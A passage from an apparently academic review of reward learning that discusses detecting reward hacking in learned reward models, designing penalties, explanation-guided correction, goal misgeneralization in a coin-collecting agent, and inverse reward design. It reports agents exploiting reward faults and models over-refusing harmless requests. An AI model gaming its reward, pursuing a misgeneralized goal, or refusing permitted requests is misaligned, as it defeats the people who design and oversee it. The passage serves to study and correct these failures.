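The flagged features did best in every case. The abstract also reports a precision above 90%, but no result in the paper matches that figure. The area under the precision-recall curve, a related measure, was 0.78 to 0.84.

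These results are weaker support for readable rewards than they appear. The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like, whereas the person reading the driver's reward had no example of speeding. The detection scores also come from adding up the flagged features automatically, so they don't measure whether a person reading the descriptions would spot the hacking.

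### Mending the reward

Noticing that the reward has no penalty for speeding is easier than choosing a good penalty. Suppose the reader subtracts 0.07 points for every minute spent driving above the speed limit, which is 50 kilometres per hour on all of route B. The table shows the reward for the trip at three speeds.

| Speed (km/h) | Minutes | Original reward | Reward with the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
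| 50 | 25.0 | −3.47 | −3.47 |
| 60 | 20.8 | −2.89 | −4.35 |
| 100 | 12.5 | −1.73 | −2.61 |

The penalty stops the car from driving at 60 but not at 100, because driving faster also shortens the time it spends speeding. This result is surprising even though every term is readable. A penalty for each kilometre driven above the limit works better. A kilometre takes 1.2 minutes at the limit, so speeding can never save more than 0.17 points per kilometre, and any larger penalty deters it at every speed.

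The usual reply to this objection is that one can run a planner on the edited reward before the car uses it. This would reveal the mistake here if the simulated car can reach 100.

People who can't write a better reward may still recognise better reasoning. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car whose data always show dogs together with pedestrians. The data fit a reward that ignores dogs, one for stopping only when a pedestrian has a dog, one for stopping for either, and one for stopping for any object, even a plastic bag. Their method works as follows:

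1. Estimate how probable each reward is from pairs of trajectories, one ranked above the other.
2. Take a situation from the data, and show a tester how much each feature contributes to the most probable reward there.
3. If the tester rejects this explanation, show one from another reward that fits the data, and ask which is closer to the right reasoning.
4. Update the probabilities and repeat until the reward passes every test.

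If the explanation gives the dog little weight when a pedestrian is present, that suggests the car won't stop for a dog alone in the road, so the tester doesn't have to think of that case.

Mahmud and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum, one exact explanation from the tester determines it completely. But that explanation is the list of weights, so a tester who could supply it could have written the reward directly. Choosing between explanations is easier. Each choice between two random explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven choices would remove about 99% of it. Real explanations aren't random, and the experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural rewards.

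In the dog example, the average penalty fell from 4.19 to 2.01, and the best possible was 2.00. In a route-planning task where roads with good mobile reception also tended to have bad accident records, the average penalty fell from 6.20 to 4.41, and the best possible was 3.58. Adding more trajectories from the same source had stopped helping in these tasks, much as more trips on the same streets add nothing in the example of the driver, schools and speed bumps.

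The type of explanation mattered. Saliency maps raised the average penalty in the dog example to 15.6, far worse than with no explanations. They show how much a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the reward, so the tester could see that dogs were important but couldn't rule out a reward for hitting them. The researchers tested five small simulated tasks, assumed correct feedback, and reported no trials with people.

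### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

A person can also correct a robot by pushing its arm, but one push changes many things. Moving the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table's edge and lengthen its path. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose changing the scene instead of the robot's movement. The robot replays its movement while the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the movement becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the correction must be about the laptop.

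Ngui and colleagues tested this with a harmless cup next to the laptop. When they corrected the robot's movement, every model learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When they moved the laptop instead, one model, which depended on hand-built inputs such as each object's type and its position relative to the gripper, learned to avoid the laptop itself. Two models that had to learn these relations avoided too wide an area, and an earlier method whose inputs contained only positions never linked the preference to the laptop. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and haven't yet run a user study, so the results show that scene edits contain the missing information but don't show whether ordinary users would supply it.

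The experiment also illustrates a serious objection to readable rewards, that a concept's name may not match what its detector measures. Somebody reading a penalty for "being near the laptop" would approve of it, even if the detector had learned a spot on the table instead. Moving the laptop can reveal the mistake. Each learned concept therefore needs its own test, in which people change one thing at a time, as Michaud and colleagues did with the goal blocks. The descriptions that GPT-4o wrote for IR³ need the same kind of test.

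Correcting one feature may also disturb others. When Merker's robot named the feature it was uncertain about, participants' demonstrations became less consistent on the features it hadn't named. Weighting old and new demonstrations separately guards against this.

### Whether the agent adopts the corrected goal

If a car plans its route by searching for the highest reward, changing the reward changes its goal. When the reward is instead used to train an agent, it shapes the agent's policy, but the agent may pursue something else in new situations.

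In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward for the coin was correct and easy to read, so no one could have predicted the failure by reading it.

Engineers can address this problem by varying the training situations, which gives the agent a reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, and by testing the trained policy as well as the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning can help, because engineers can infer a reward from the trained agent's behaviour and compare it with the reward they intended. But this comparison cannot distinguish the two goals if the coin is always at the end, because both explain the agent's behaviour equally well.

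Beigi and colleagues provide some evidence that correcting a reward changes a trained model. They trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new models' responses to the original models' in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. They then subtracted the flagged features from the reward and continued training. The table compares the result with the original training and with InfoRM, the best of the earlier remedies on these measures.

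| Training | Gap between training reward and true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Flagged features penalised | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The corrected models behaved better on the faults the researchers had targeted. This is good evidence that editing the reward can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show what the models would pursue in situations unlike the tests.

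### Why not just say it?

Language models can now follow goals written in ordinary language, which seems to make demonstrations unnecessary. The driver could tell her car to get to the shop quickly, avoid schools and never speed. She would supply the missing rule in one sentence that anyone could read and change.

This objection is largely right for a rule or a list of objectives. A person can say "Keep the cup away from the laptop" in a moment, but Ngui and colleagues needed a new kind of correction to convey it. If people already know what they want in these terms, asking them to demonstrate it is a roundabout way to find out.

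But an instruction to be quick and avoid schools doesn't specify how much extra travel time is acceptable to avoid a school. The car still has to decide whether to take a detour of 10 minutes or 40, and the driver may not be able to give it a number. If a language model supplies the number, it will be an estimate of what a typical driver would accept, whereas the driver's own trips are evidence of what she would accept.

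Words also leave the concepts undefined. "Near a school" might mean on the same street or in the same neighbourhood, and it might or might not apply on Sundays. If a system uses a neural network to interpret the phrase, what the network detects can differ from what the phrase means, just as a learned reward's concepts can differ from their names.

Several methods already combine language with demonstrations. For Merker's robot, for instance, GPT-5.2 used a written description of the task to remove irrelevant features, and demonstrations then determined the weights on the remaining features. This seems the most sensible way to divide the work, though none of these studies compares it with using instructions alone.

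### Rewards that nobody reads

Leike and colleagues proposed learning a reward model from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it. Like inverse optimal control, this separates the agent's goal from how it achieves it, but the reward model can be a neural network that nobody inspects. RLHF has made this approach common for language models. It suits goals such as helpfulness, which people can judge more easily than define.

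The main drawback of an opaque reward model is that a fault can go unnoticed until the agent exploits it. Testing the model's behaviour and collecting more feedback, without understanding the reward, is reasonable when the tests cover the situations that matter and a failure during testing does little harm. However, the reward that favoured an absence of goal blocks passed such a test because the grid had no object that removed them.

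Reading an opaque reward after training is a compromise, and IR³ gives some idea of how much performance is lost. In one comparison, the judge preferred a model trained on the reconstructed reward to the original in 48.1% of cases. Direct preference optimisation, which trains without a separate reward, reached 49.6%, and plain imitation reached 38.5%. Having a reward to inspect therefore reduced performance only slightly. However, a simplified account of the reward may leave out the fault. For this reason, Michaud and colleagues examined the network itself instead of fitting a decision tree to it as earlier researchers had done.

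### Treating a written reward as evidence

Another approach gives up the assumption that anyone will get the reward right. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from a reward that a designer has written and treat it as evidence about what she wants. They assume that she chose it because it produced good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If $\tilde w$ are the weights she wrote, $w^*$ the weights she really wants and $\mu(\tilde w)$ the feature totals that $\tilde w$ leads to in that environment, then

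$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\,\beta\, w^* \cdot\, \mu(\tilde w)}.$$

The agent uses this to work out which true weights are plausible. It can then plan cautiously, for example by choosing the behaviour that does best under the worst plausible weights.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for crossing grass and dirt, and the agent later encounters lava. Her environment had no lava, so the weight the reward gives it, even if zero, is almost no evidence of what she wants. A cautious agent goes around it. Mahmud and colleagues used a version of this task. A standard method learned to cross the lava, and most kinds of explanation feedback corrected this.

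The same applies to the missing penalty for speeding. While the limiter was on, rewards with and without the penalty produced the same trips, so the omission isn't evidence that the driver likes to speed. A car that reasoned this way would stay within the speed limit after the limiter was removed, even if nobody reading the reward had noticed that the penalty was missing.

A cautious car would treat harmless novelties, such as a new road surface, with equal caution. Readable features reduce this problem, because the car can show the driver which feature is uncertain and the driver can answer in a few words. But the uncertainty covers only features in the car's list. If the list contains minutes and schools but not speed, neither cautious planning nor a question to the driver will help, so somebody still has to anticipate speeding.
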